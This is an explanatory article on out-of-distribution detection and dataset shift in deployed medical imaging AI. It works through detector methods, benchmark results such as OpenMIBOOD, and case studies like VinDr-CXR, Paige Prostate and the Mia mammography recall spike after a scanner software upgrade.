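# Out-of-distribution detection in deployed medical imaging systems

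## What does it mean for an image to lie outside a system's validated scope?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods recognise images that differ from those on which developers built and tested an AI system. In medicine, such systems analyse X-rays, CT scans, skin photographs and digitised tissue slides. Developers can show how well a system performs only for certain scanners, protocols, patients and conditions, which make up its validated scope. Hospitals buy new machines and see new patients, so the system eventually receives images from outside that scope, and it usually processes them like any others. An OOD detector runs alongside the system, scores how unfamiliar each image is and flags any image whose score passes a threshold.

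An imaging system can perform worse in a hospital than it did in development. VinDr-CXR sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Its developers trained it on images from several Vietnamese hospitals, then installed it at Phu Tho General Hospital, which had supplied none of them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, compared its output with the radiologists' reports on 6,285 examinations from November and December 2020. Its F1 score was 0.653, compared with 0.831 on the developers' own validation images.

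F1 puts two kinds of error into one number:

F1 = TP / (TP + (FP + FN)/2)

TP is the number of abnormal films the system labeled abnormal, FP the number of normal films it labeled abnormal, and FN the number of abnormal films it labeled normal. A perfect system scores 1. At Phu Tho the system correctly labeled 68.6% of 1,756 abnormal films and 83.9% of 4,529 normal ones. That makes roughly 1,205 true positives, 729 false positives and 551 false negatives, for a score of 0.653.

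Conditions at the hospital differed from those in the laboratory in several ways. Abnormal films made up 48.4% of the training set but 27.9% of the films at the hospital. The training images came from both computed radiography and digital radiography machines, while the hospital used only digital ones. Many of the abnormal films that the system missed showed broken ribs or collarbones, and such fractures appeared in only 0.46% of the training images. The standard for judging the system also changed, from labels that radiologists made for that purpose in the laboratory to reports that the hospital's radiologists wrote with clinical information the system never received.

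The first of these changes matters because F1 falls when disease becomes rarer, even if the system handles each film exactly as before. There are fewer true positives relative to false alarms. With the hospital's detection rates and the training set's 48.4% of abnormal films, F1 would have been about 0.74. If the validation images had the same mix as the training images, roughly half of the drop came from the patient mix alone, and a detector that examines films one at a time could not have detected that change. Each missed fracture, by contrast, was a silent failure, meaning a wrong output that came with no warning.

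VinDr-CXR did check its input. One program read the tags stored with each image and let through only chest images from the expected types of machine. A small neural network then rejected everything except frontal views. A frontal chest film with a broken rib passes both checks, because they test only what kind of image it is, not whether anyone has shown that the system works on such films.

### Training data, validated scope and intended use

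People often confuse a system's training data, validated scope and intended use. The training data are the images the model learned from. The validated scope covers the scanners, protocols, patients and conditions for which someone has shown the system's performance by testing it. The intended use is the manufacturer's legal statement of what the device is for, on whom it should be used and with which inputs.

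All three differ for Paige Prostate, software that marks the spot on a prostate biopsy slide most likely to contain cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in September 2021. According to FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN200080)*, the intended use covers needle biopsies of the prostate, preserved in formalin and paraffin and stained with haematoxylin and eosin, the standard pair of dyes. It names one scanner, the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner, and one viewing program. The user is a pathologist who has already reviewed the slide, and the output may not serve as the primary diagnosis. The US rule for such software, in eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, requires the label to name the specimen, the inputs, the users and the scanners, and to describe situations in which the device may fail.

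The model was trained on different data, 33,543 slide images from a single American site and another make of scanner, the Leica Aperio AT2, according to the FDA's summary, which Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* reproduces in full. *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer*, a briefing from NICE, the British body that assesses health technology, identifies the source as Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center.

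The company tested the software's accuracy on 728 other slides, all scanned on a single Philips machine. More than half came from 217 outside sites. The software correctly cleared 96.7% of benign slides from the internal site and 91.9% of those from outside sites. The FDA attributed the difference to possible variation in patients and slide preparation, but the confidence intervals overlap, so chance may also have contributed. Sensitivity was about the same, at 94.1% for internal slides and 94.9% for outside slides.

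These three sets do not match exactly. The intended use does not exclude men who have already had treatment, but only two of the 311 cancer slides in the accuracy study showed treatment-related changes, so a slide from such a man is within the intended use but barely within the validated scope. Conversely, slides from the Leica scanner closely resemble the training data, but American laboratories may not use that scanner with the product. European laboratories may use it. Yousfi and Retamero (2026), writing for the product's current owner, Tempus, report in *The landmark journey of Paige Prostate* that the product gained European certification in 2025 for four scanners, including the Leica AT2. The American wording on Tempus' *AI-ENABLED PATHOLOGY* page still lists only the Philips scanner.

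This matters for OOD detection because a detector compares an image with reference data that someone has chosen, not with the label. If Paige Prostate's developers had used their training slides as the reference, a detector might have accepted every Leica slide and flagged the Philips ones, which is the opposite of what the American label requires.

Newer statements can be more specific about patients. FDA's summary limits ArteraAI Prostate, which estimates the long-term risk from a prostate cancer, to men 55 or older and to biopsies taken before any treatment. It also warns that the validation included only 72 African American patients. African American patients are within the intended use, but the evidence for them is limited.

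### Four kinds of shift

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) points out that performance on test images often fails to carry over to the clinic because the data differ. Several terms in common use come from its classification of these differences. To distinguish them, let X be the image and Y the disease. Then P(Y) is how common each disease is, and P(X|Y) is how a given disease looks in the images.

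Acquisition shift is a change in how images are made, such as a new scanner, protocol, stain or processing software. P(X|Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of equipment that renders the same pathology differently. Paige's developers produced an unusually clean example when they scanned the same 5,598 glass slides on both a Leica and a Philips scanner, which gave different images of identical tissue.

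An unseen condition is a disease or finding absent from the classes the system learned. In the notation, Y takes a value outside those classes. COVID-19 pneumonia was an unseen condition for every chest X-ray system built before 2020. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) uses it as its example of a new class appearing after deployment.

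Population shift is a change in who is imaged, for example in age, sex, ethnicity or other illnesses. Children are a good test because their anatomy and diseases differ from adults'. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) trained eight models on adult chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays of adults and children. On adult X-rays, the models had about a 92% chance of scoring a random image with a given finding above a random image without it, averaged over five labels. On children's X-rays, the chance was about 78%. Some of that gap may come from the labels, because three radiologists annotated each adult training image, while one annotated each child's image.

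Prevalence shift is a change in how common a disease is among the people imaged, P(Y), while P(X|Y) stays the same. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), 36 of 78 test cases at Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a commercial collection. Prevalence affects how often a given output is correct. At the detection rates measured in Phu Tho, a call of "abnormal" is right about 80% of the time when 48.4% of films are abnormal, but about 62% when 27.9% are. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) therefore treats prevalence shift as a problem of recalibrating the probabilities, resetting the decision rule and choosing the right measure of performance.

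Terms for these shifts vary. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for classes absent from training and "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between image and label intact. Shifts usually occur together. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists scanner, prevalence and population as differences between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two of the best-known American chest X-ray collections. If a model does worse on MIMIC-CXR than on CheXpert, the drop alone does not show which of these differences caused it.

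### Why the system answers anyway

A typical classifier computes one raw score z for each class on its list and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1 across a system's classes, with no share for "none of these". A hypothetical system from 2019 with three classes, normal, bacterial pneumonia and tuberculosis, might give a film of COVID-19 pneumonia raw scores of 1, 5 and 2. Softmax turns these into a probability of about 94% for bacterial pneumonia, even though the correct diagnosis is not one of the classes.

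That 94% is no safeguard, because the formula only compares the classes with one another. If 10 were subtracted from each raw score, the film would match all three classes very poorly, but the probability would still be 94%. Doubling the scores to 2, 10 and 4, as can happen when an odd image triggers the network's internal features unusually strongly, raises the probability to 99.7%. Training does not correct this, because every training image belongs to one of the three classes, so the network is never penalized for assigning a high probability to one of them when an image belongs to none. Adding a fourth class called "other" helps only as far as developers can collect examples of it, and in 2019 they could not have collected images of COVID-19.

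Systems with other designs have the same problem. Some score each finding separately and can return low scores for all of them, which a reader will take to mean the film is healthy. Paige Prostate classifies each slide as either suspicious or not suspicious. A system's confidence tends to give some indication of whether an image is unfamiliar, and the simplest detectors use it, but high confidence does not establish that the image belongs to any of the system's classes.

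### One image or a stream of images

An OOD detector judges a single image, ideally before anyone acts on the output. Drift monitoring checks whether a stream of images, taken together, has moved away from the reference data. For example, a batch of 200 films with the training set's mix would contain about 97 abnormal ones, give or take 7, while a batch with the Phu Tho hospital's mix would contain about 56. The hospital batch would be clearly unusual, even though every film in it might be ordinary.

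Koch and colleagues (2024) simulated both situations in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. Some simulations changed only the mix of images, for instance by keeping only those from female patients, so the source data still contained images similar to each one. Another introduced images of insufficient quality, which the source data did not contain. A detector that examines single images can detect only the second kind of shift. Monitoring can in principle detect either, but it needs a batch of images, and one unusual image in a thousand will hardly change the batch's average.

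Hospitals could also watch for drift by tracking the system's accuracy over time, but Huang and colleagues note that this requires experts to keep labelling new images. They consider it more practical to compare incoming images with the training data using a statistical two-sample test. Such a test can show that the images have changed, but not whether the system's outputs have become worse. Similarly, a flag on a single image doesn't establish that the output for that image is wrong.

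### How researchers score a detector

Almost every study of OOD detectors uses the same two measures. Suppose a detector scores ten images for unfamiliarity from 0 to 100. Five are in-distribution, meaning they resemble the reference data, and score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 70. The other five are OOD and score 35, 75, 80, 85 and 90.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random OOD image as more unfamiliar than a random in-distribution one. Five images of each kind make 25 pairs. The OOD image with a score of 35 ranks as more unfamiliar than three of the in-distribution images, and the other four OOD images rank as more unfamiliar than all five, so the detector ranks 23 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a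 hospital has to choose a threshold before it can flag images.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is measured at a fixed threshold, which researchers set in one of two ways. Some set it so that the detector flags 95% of the OOD images, then count the false alarms on in-distribution images. With only five OOD images, 95% means all five, so the threshold has to be just below 35. The detector then also flags the in-distribution images at 40 and 70, and FPR95 is 40%. Others set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the in-distribution images, then count the OOD images it also accepts. The threshold is then just above 70, the detector misses only the OOD image at 35, and FPR95 is 20%. The detector and scores are the same in both cases, but the first figure measures false alarms and the second measures missed OOD images, so an FPR95 is hard to interpret without knowing which convention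 was used.

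## How does a detector decide that an image is unfamiliar?

OOD detectors differ mainly in where their unfamiliarity scores come from. The cheapest source is the output that the classifier has already computed.

### Confidence in the output

The simplest detector takes the classifier's highest softmax probability and flags the image if it is low:

unfamiliarity = 1 − max p(class k)

This fails whenever an unfamiliar image gets a high probability, like the 94% that the hypothetical three-class system gave a film of COVID-19 pneumonia. The energy score uses the raw scores z instead, and keeps information that softmax throws away:

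E = −T × log(exp(z_1/T) + exp(z_2/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

T is a constant, usually 1, and a higher energy means a less familiar image. The COVID-19 film had raw scores of 1, 5 and 2, so its energy is −5.07. Subtracting 10 from each score raises the energy to 4.93 but leaves the softmax probability at 94%. An energy detector can therefore flag a film that matches every class poorly. It doesn't help with unfamiliar images that produce unusually high scores, because higher scores lower the energy. If the film's original scores double to 2, 10 and 4, its energy falls to −10.00 and the film looks more familiar.

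Both scores can miss images that are very unlike the training images. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a skin-lesion classifier on chest X-rays. They set each threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of skin images, then counted how many X-rays it also accepted. With ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, the softmax detector accepted 79% of the X-rays in a pneumonia collection and the energy detector accepted 51%. With the larger ResNet-50, both accepted 99%. A ResNet-50 trained on tissue images did much better on the same X-rays, accepting 16% with softmax and 6% with energy, but it accepted over 90% of everyday photographs with either score.

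One detector hides the regions of an image that most influenced the classifier's answer and measures how much the classifier's internal description of the image changes. The description of a familiar image should change a lot, because the classifier relied on those regions. The detector accepted 0.6% of the pneumonia X-rays as familiar with the smaller skin classifier and 2.9% with the larger one. All the test outliers came from a different field of medicine or from outside medicine, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would recognize images from a new scanner or of an unfamiliar skin disease.

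### Disagreement between networks

A second approach makes several predictions for the same image and treats variation among them as a sign that the image may be unfamiliar. A deep ensemble uses several networks, each trained separately from a different random starting point. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly, switching off a random part of it each time.

One common measure of disagreement uses entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely:

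disagreement = H(average of the answers) − average of H(each answer)

Suppose two networks classify an image as normal or pneumonia. One gives pneumonia a probability of 95% and the other gives it 5%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The disagreement is the difference, 0.71 bits. If both networks had given 50%, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be 0. The measure therefore distinguishes an image on which the networks' predictions differ from one on which both predictions are uncertain.

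However, networks that learn the same classes from the same images can easily make the same mistake. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) trained networks to recognise fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays of people with no medical devices, then tested whether detectors flagged X-rays with pacemakers as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.58 for both softmax and Monte Carlo dropout, and 0.60 for an ensemble of three networks.

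### Distance from the training images

A network processes an image in layers, each of which produces a set of numbers called features. Classifiers compute their raw scores from the features of the last hidden layer. Many different images can lead to the same scores, so a detector that uses the features has more information than one that uses only the scores.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the average of the training images, relative to how much the training images vary:

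D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of features, μ is their mean over the training images and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For two uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variances 4 and 1, the formula becomes D² = z_1²/4 + z_2²/1. The points (4,0) and (0,4) are both 4 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 16/4 = 4 and 16/1 = 16. If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of training images have a squared distance below 5.99. A detector with that threshold flags only (0,4).

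The distance also accounts for correlations between features. If two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, they usually rise and fall together. The point (2,2) then has a squared distance of 4.4, while (2,−2) has a squared distance of 40, although neither feature is unusual on its own. When there are several classes, the detector computes the distance to each class's mean and keeps the smallest.

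Researchers usually measure this distance at the last hidden layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested whether that is the right place by measuring it after every operation in a ResNet-18. They first pasted grey squares onto chest X-rays. The squares were easiest to detect at the early layers and hard to detect at the last hidden layer. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth, and the combination of layers that worked best for one shape worsened detection of the other.

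They then tested real X-rays, after labelling half of the frontal images in CheXpert by hand for pacemakers and other devices. The AUROC for pacemakers was 0.57 at the last hidden layer and 0.75 at the best layer. For a network trained only on men's X-rays and tested on women's, it was 0.56 at the last hidden layer and 0.72 at the best layer, which was not the same layer as for pacemakers. Adding up the distances from all layers gave an AUROC of about 0.64 in both tests. Leaving out the last hidden layer raised it to 0.71 for pacemakers and 0.70 for women's X-rays.

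Nobody knows which layer is best without having seen the outliers. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore proposed using four detectors at different depths and flagging an image whenever any of them crosses its threshold. This gave a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, against 68.1% for the best weighted combination of layers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the proportion of OOD images caught and the proportion of in-distribution images accepted. They chose the four thresholds using the same kinds of outliers they tested on, so 71.4% is closer to an upper limit than to what a hospital should expect.

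A mean can also be a poor summary of the training images. If their features form a ring, the mean lies in the empty middle, and an image at the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 although no training image resembles it. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by measuring the distance to the closest training image, or to the k-th closest so that one odd training image has less influence. But it has to store the features of every image it compares against.

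The features need not come from the diagnostic classifier. A foundation model is a network trained on a very large and varied collection of images, and its features are useful for many tasks. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a detector built on one such model, DINOv2, which it leaves unchanged. The model cuts each reference image into patches and the detector stores the features of every patch. For a new image, it finds the stored patch most similar to each new patch and computes:

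distance = 1 − cosine similarity

A patch whose best match has a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.05, and one whose best match has a similarity of 0.4 scores 0.6. The scores form a map that shows where the image is unusual. A few reference images are enough to start.

Work from 2026 continues in this direction. *Spatial Autoregressive Modeling of DINOv3 Embeddings for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) builds a spatial model of features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026) handles entire tissue slides without training a new network. *MaRS* (2026) still uses the Mahalanobis distance, as does *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) for tissue from preclinical drug studies.

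### Reconstruction and likelihood

Some detectors ignore the classifier and use a separate model of what in-distribution images look like. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. Developers train it only on in-distribution images and expect it to rebuild other images badly. The score is the average squared difference between the n pixels x of the original and the pixels x̂ of the copy:

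score = (1/n) × Σ (x_i − x̂_i)²

Averaging an autoencoder's reconstruction error over the whole image can hide a small abnormality. Suppose the error is normally 0.002 per pixel, and a lesion covering 1% of the image has an error of 0.04 per pixel. The score for the whole image rises only to about 0.0024, and that increase may be smaller than the ordinary difference between two healthy patients' scores. An autoencoder may also reconstruct unfamiliar images well if it has learned to copy edges and textures in general.

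Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. To use one as a detector, developers add noise to the new image, let the model remove it and compare the result with the original. The model replaces the lost detail based on its training images, so an unfamiliar structure tends to disappear. If developers add too little noise, the structure survives, and if they add too much, the model also replaces the patient's ordinary anatomy.

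Normalizing flows compute a likelihood. A flow is a reversible function f that turns images into random noise with a known, simple distribution. The likelihood of an image x is then:

log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Flagging only images with a low likelihood can fail badly when there are many features. Take 1,000 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. The most likely point has every feature at exactly 0, and its log-likelihood is about 500 higher than that of a typical sample. Yet the squared distance of samples from this point is almost always between 900 and 1,100, so practically none come near it. A blank image could map to this point and receive the highest likelihood of all. Developers can instead flag both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods.

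### Training with example outliers

None of these methods needs examples of OOD images in principle. If developers have some, they can use them in training. One method, outlier exposure, adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss on in-distribution images + λ × uniformity loss on outliers

The uniformity loss is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, and λ sets its weight in training. With three classes, an outlier that gets probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% has a uniformity loss of 3.08, compared with 1.10 if it gets a third for each. Training therefore penalizes confident predictions on outliers, which ordinary training does not. Developers can also leave the classifier unchanged and train a small second classifier to separate in-distribution from OOD images by their features, as the survey *Out-of-distribution Detection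 in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes.

The detector may learn to recognise little beyond the examples it was trained on. For instance, a network trained to give low confidence when skin photographs contain rulers or text labels may still give high confidence when shown a rare tumour.

### From one image to a stream of images

Drift monitoring can use any of these scores because it averages them over many images. Suppose a detector's score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference data, and an update to the scanner's software raises the mean by 0.3. This shift is too small to detect from a single image. A threshold that flags the top 5% of reference images will flag about 9% of the new ones, but no individual flag is enough to identify the cause.

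The average score of 100 images varies much less than a single score. Its standard error is 1/√100 = 0.1, so the same shift lies 3 standard errors from the reference mean. Without drift, an average would land at least that far away, in either direction, in only about one in 370 batches. With 25 images, the standard error is 0.2 and the shift is only 1.5 standard errors, which happens by chance in about 13% of batches. Detecting a shift half as large with the same certainty takes four times as many images.

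This calculation assumes that the images are independent. If the 100 images are four nearly identical views of each of 25 patients, they carry little more information than 25 images. The average also misses changes that cancel out, such as when half the scores rise and half fall. Monitoring systems may therefore compare the whole distribution of scores, not only its mean.

### Which detectors work on medical images?

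*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. All are post-hoc methods, which developers can add to a finished classifier without retraining it. The comparison therefore covers confidence, dropout and feature distance, but not autoencoders, diffusion models or training with example outliers.

The datasets form three benchmarks, each built around one classifier. In MIDOG, the classifier separates dividing cells from lookalikes and other tissue in tiny crops from stained tissue slides. In PhaKIR, it identifies the surgical instrument in frames from gallbladder operations. In OASIS-3, it separates brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of people with normal cognition.

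Each benchmark contains three grades of shift. Covariate-shifted images keep the original classes but look different because of a different scanner, smoke in the operating field or a different MRI sequence. Near-OOD images show related but new content, such as other tumours, other instruments or brains with strokes. Far-OOD images come from a different medical setting, such as cataract surgery or heart scans. The table gives the AUROC of six of the detectors.

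| Benchmark and shift | MDSEns | ViM | Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | Nearest neighbour | Softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG, covariate | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| MIDOG, near | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| MIDOG, far | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| PhaKIR, covariate | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| PhaKIR, near | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
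| PhaKIR, far | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| OASIS-3, covariate | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| OASIS-3, near | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| OASIS-3, far | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

MDSEns combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers. ViM builds on a method called Residual, which uses only the directions in which the training images hardly vary. In the example with variances of 4 and 1, Residual would ignore the first feature and score (4,0) as 0 and (0,4) as 4. ViM treats Residual's score as the raw score of an imaginary extra class and computes an energy from all the classes' raw scores.

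MDSEns ranks first by a wide margin, with an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.96 against 0.81 for ViM, but its layer weights were fitted to in-distribution and OOD examples from the same near-OOD collections used for testing. This gave it an advantage over the other methods, which used these examples at most to adjust a few settings.

It also detects changes in acquisition far better than changes in disease. Its AUROC was 0.72 and 0.74 on two near-OOD tumour sets in MIDOG that came from the same institution and scanner as the training slides, but at least 0.98 on every set where the imaging had changed too. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which respond to colours and edges. The 2024 survey had already reported that Mahalanobis methods tend to do poorly when only the content of an image changes.

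The gap is clearer in the false alarm rate (FPR95), which was 84% for MDSEns on the first of those two tumour sets. This appears to mean that the detector flagged 211 of the 251 familiar images when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the new tumour's images. The paper describes the threshold differently, as one that classifies 95% of in-distribution images correctly. But the published MIDOG values are all multiples of 1/251, which suggests that they are fractions of the 251-image in-distribution test set.

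Many of the AUROCs for softmax and energy are below 0.5, so in those tests the classifier was usually more confident about OOD images than about familiar ones. In PhaKIR, frames that the classifier labelled "grasper" had an average probability of 79% if they came from the original operations and 94% if they came from robotic surgery on pigs, because the features of unfamiliar instruments were often close to that class's features. Monte Carlo dropout did no better than softmax, as both had an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.53. This benchmark's version of dropout averages the raw scores over repeated runs, so it doesn't directly measure how much the runs disagree.

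A detector that relies on a classifier's features can miss whatever the classifier has learned to ignore. MDSEns, for example, reached an AUROC of 0.84 for heavy smoke but only 0.46 for medium smoke. The classifier had learned to rely on instruments, so its features contained little information about smoke elsewhere in the frame.

The ranking was very different on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. MDSEns, Residual and last-layer Mahalanobis ranked first, third and fourth on near-OOD medical images, but they were the three worst methods on near-OOD photographs. SCALE, which rescales the network's features before computing an energy, had the best AUROC on photographs, 0.81, but only 0.60 on medical images.

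Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than photographs and that medical classifiers have fewer classes, which may keep the features of familiar images closer together. They did not test this explanation, but the standard deviation of pixel brightness was about 0.15 in MIDOG and PhaKIR, compared with 0.23 in ImageNet. Weak classifiers may also help explain the advantage of feature-based methods, since confidence is informative only if the classifier is good at its task, and these classifiers had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.82. The advantage does not depend on MDSEns alone. Without it, the feature-based methods' average near-OOD AUROC would be 0.61, 0.65 and 0.91 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.56, 0.49 and 0.52 for methods that use only the output.

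### Comparing an image with data that cannot be shared

Means and covariances only summarize the training data, so comparing a new image directly with the training images might detect more. But the company that trained the system usually cannot send patients' images to every hospital that buys it, and the hospital may not be able to send its images to the company. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make the comparison without moving images from either site.

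One method trains a new network for each image it checks. The network's only task is to tell that image apart from the training images. It should need few training steps if the image contains something unusual, and many if the image looks like the others. The number of steps is the score, and a lower score means a less familiar image.

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The company and the hospital start with the same network parameters, which initially come from the diagnostic classifier.
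2. The company adjusts its copy to answer "training image" for its images, and the hospital adjusts its copy to answer "new image" for its single image.
3. The hospital sends its adjusted parameters to the company, which computes a weighted average and sends it back:

new parameters = 0.8 × company's parameters + 0.2 × hospital's parameters

The rounds stop when the network has recognised the new image five times in a row and classifies at least 85% of the training images correctly. If each side takes just one training step per round, the result is mathematically identical to training in one place. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, it is the same as training on a batch of 16 training images and four copies of the new one. In practice, each side takes more steps per round to reduce communication, so the match is only approximate.

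Two additions improve the method. The hospital randomly crops, flips or otherwise alters its image during training, because without these changes the network could memorise the image quickly whether or not it is unusual. The company can restrict the comparison to training images of the class that the diagnostic system predicted, so a lesion predicted to be benign is compared only with benign ones.

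Wagner and colleagues tested the method on 12 detection tasks. On chest X-rays with pacemakers, a task taken from Anthony and Kamnitsas, it had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the best alternative and 0.56 for the Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer. It reached 0.88 for rulers on skin images and 0.67 for text on breast ultrasound images. On the near-OOD tumours in MIDOG it averaged 0.69, the highest average in the comparison. The comparison did not include MDSEns, which had scored 0.92 on the same tumour sets using example outliers. For the two tumours imaged on the original scanner, the new method reached only about 0.6.

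Each check takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes and needs a connection to the company throughout. That delay may be acceptable for a biopsy that a pathologist will read the next day, but less so for an emergency scan. The images stay at the hospital, but the parameters it shares are trained on one patient's image and could reveal something about it, so the exchange needs its own privacy protections.

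### Why no detector can catch every outlier

Better features and more direct comparisons can improve detection, but there is a limit to what any method can achieve. Fang, Li and colleagues used learning theory to study this limit in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection learnable if, given enough training images, a method comes as close as desired to the best result possible for its type of detector. Their analysis assumes that all the training images are in-distribution and that later images also include outliers from an unknown distribution. They proved that detection is not learnable if the outliers can come from any distribution.

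Suppose two hospitals use the same detector, trained on the same images, a few of which show a certain faint shadow. At the first hospital, every image with the shadow is ordinary, so the best detector would accept them all. At the second, a new disease causes the same shadow and accounts for nine in ten of the images that show it, so the best detector would flag them all. Nothing in the training images indicates which hospital the detector will work in, so it treats images with the shadow the same way in both, and its results are far from the best possible in at least one. More training images of the same kind would not help.

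The proof depends on allowing every possible outlier. Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable, which restrict the distributions that can occur. A detector can therefore be reliable for pacemakers or for a particular change of stain, and anyone who claims it works has to specify which outliers it covers.

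## Do detectors notice a changed scanner in radiology?

A breast screening service in north-east Scotland provides a clear example of how changing imaging equipment can disturb an AI system. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen and NHS Grampian tested Mia, a commercial system from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on mammograms from 55,916 women screened between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia gives each woman's images a score from 0 to 1 and suggests recalling her for more tests if the score reaches a threshold. The researchers ran it on stored images, so it did not affect anyone's care, and published their results in 2023.

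At Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service recalled 5.0%. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers. These included Hologic, which made the Scottish machines, but Kheiron had not evaluated Mia on the model used there, the Selenia Dimensions. The company therefore used a sample of local screens to set a higher threshold of 0.2938.

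The researchers found the second problem when they plotted Mia's monthly recall rate at the new threshold. On four of the five machines, the rate suddenly rose about threefold, from between 8.3% and 13.2% to between 23.8% and 38.6%. The rises happened on different dates, so the researchers checked the metadata in the image headers. Each rise coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine had no upgrade during the study.

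The upgrade is a convincing explanation. Kheiron did not update Mia during the study, and the staggered dates make it unlikely that the women attending had changed. The first human reader of each mammogram also recalled about as many women after the upgrade as before it.

The researchers did not report using an OOD detector or automatic drift monitoring, and they noticed the change only by looking back over Mia's recalls. A hospital could count recalls while a system is running, because this requires no diagnoses. If Mia normally recalled 11% of women, fewer than 1 in 200 batches of 100 women would contain more than 20 recalls. At a recall rate of 30%, the average batch would contain 30.

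Kheiron then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. The researchers tested these thresholds on 45,444 screens that the company had not used to set them. Mia's recall rate fell from 48.3% with the preset threshold to 13.0%, still above the 9% that British screening standards allow. Mia also caught fewer cancers, 277 out of 303 instead of 298. The first human reader caught 261 and recalled 5.4% of women.

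### Correcting the scores without new diagnoses

Kheiron needed data from women with confirmed diagnoses to set the new thresholds, and in screening those diagnoses can take years to collect. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) proposed a correction that needs only the system's scores. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron.

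The method assumes that a new machine changes the scores without changing how well they separate cancers from healthy breasts. It then matches the distribution of scores from the new machine to the distribution from a reference machine:

aligned score = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(score))

F_new gives the share of women on the new machine who score at or below a given score, and F_ref⁻¹ returns the score with the same share at or below it on the reference machine. Suppose 90% of women score below 0.30 on the old machine and 90% score below 0.45 on the new one. A score of 0.45 on the new machine then becomes 0.30, so the hospital can keep its threshold of 0.30 and will still recall one woman in ten.

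Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on a standard 50-layer network they had trained themselves, not on Mia. They chose a threshold that gave equal sensitivity and specificity on 3,221 cases from Hologic equipment in the UK. They applied the network to about 4,000 cases from each of three other manufacturers. In each of 500 repetitions, they used 1,000 cases to fit the correction and 2,500 others to measure its effect.

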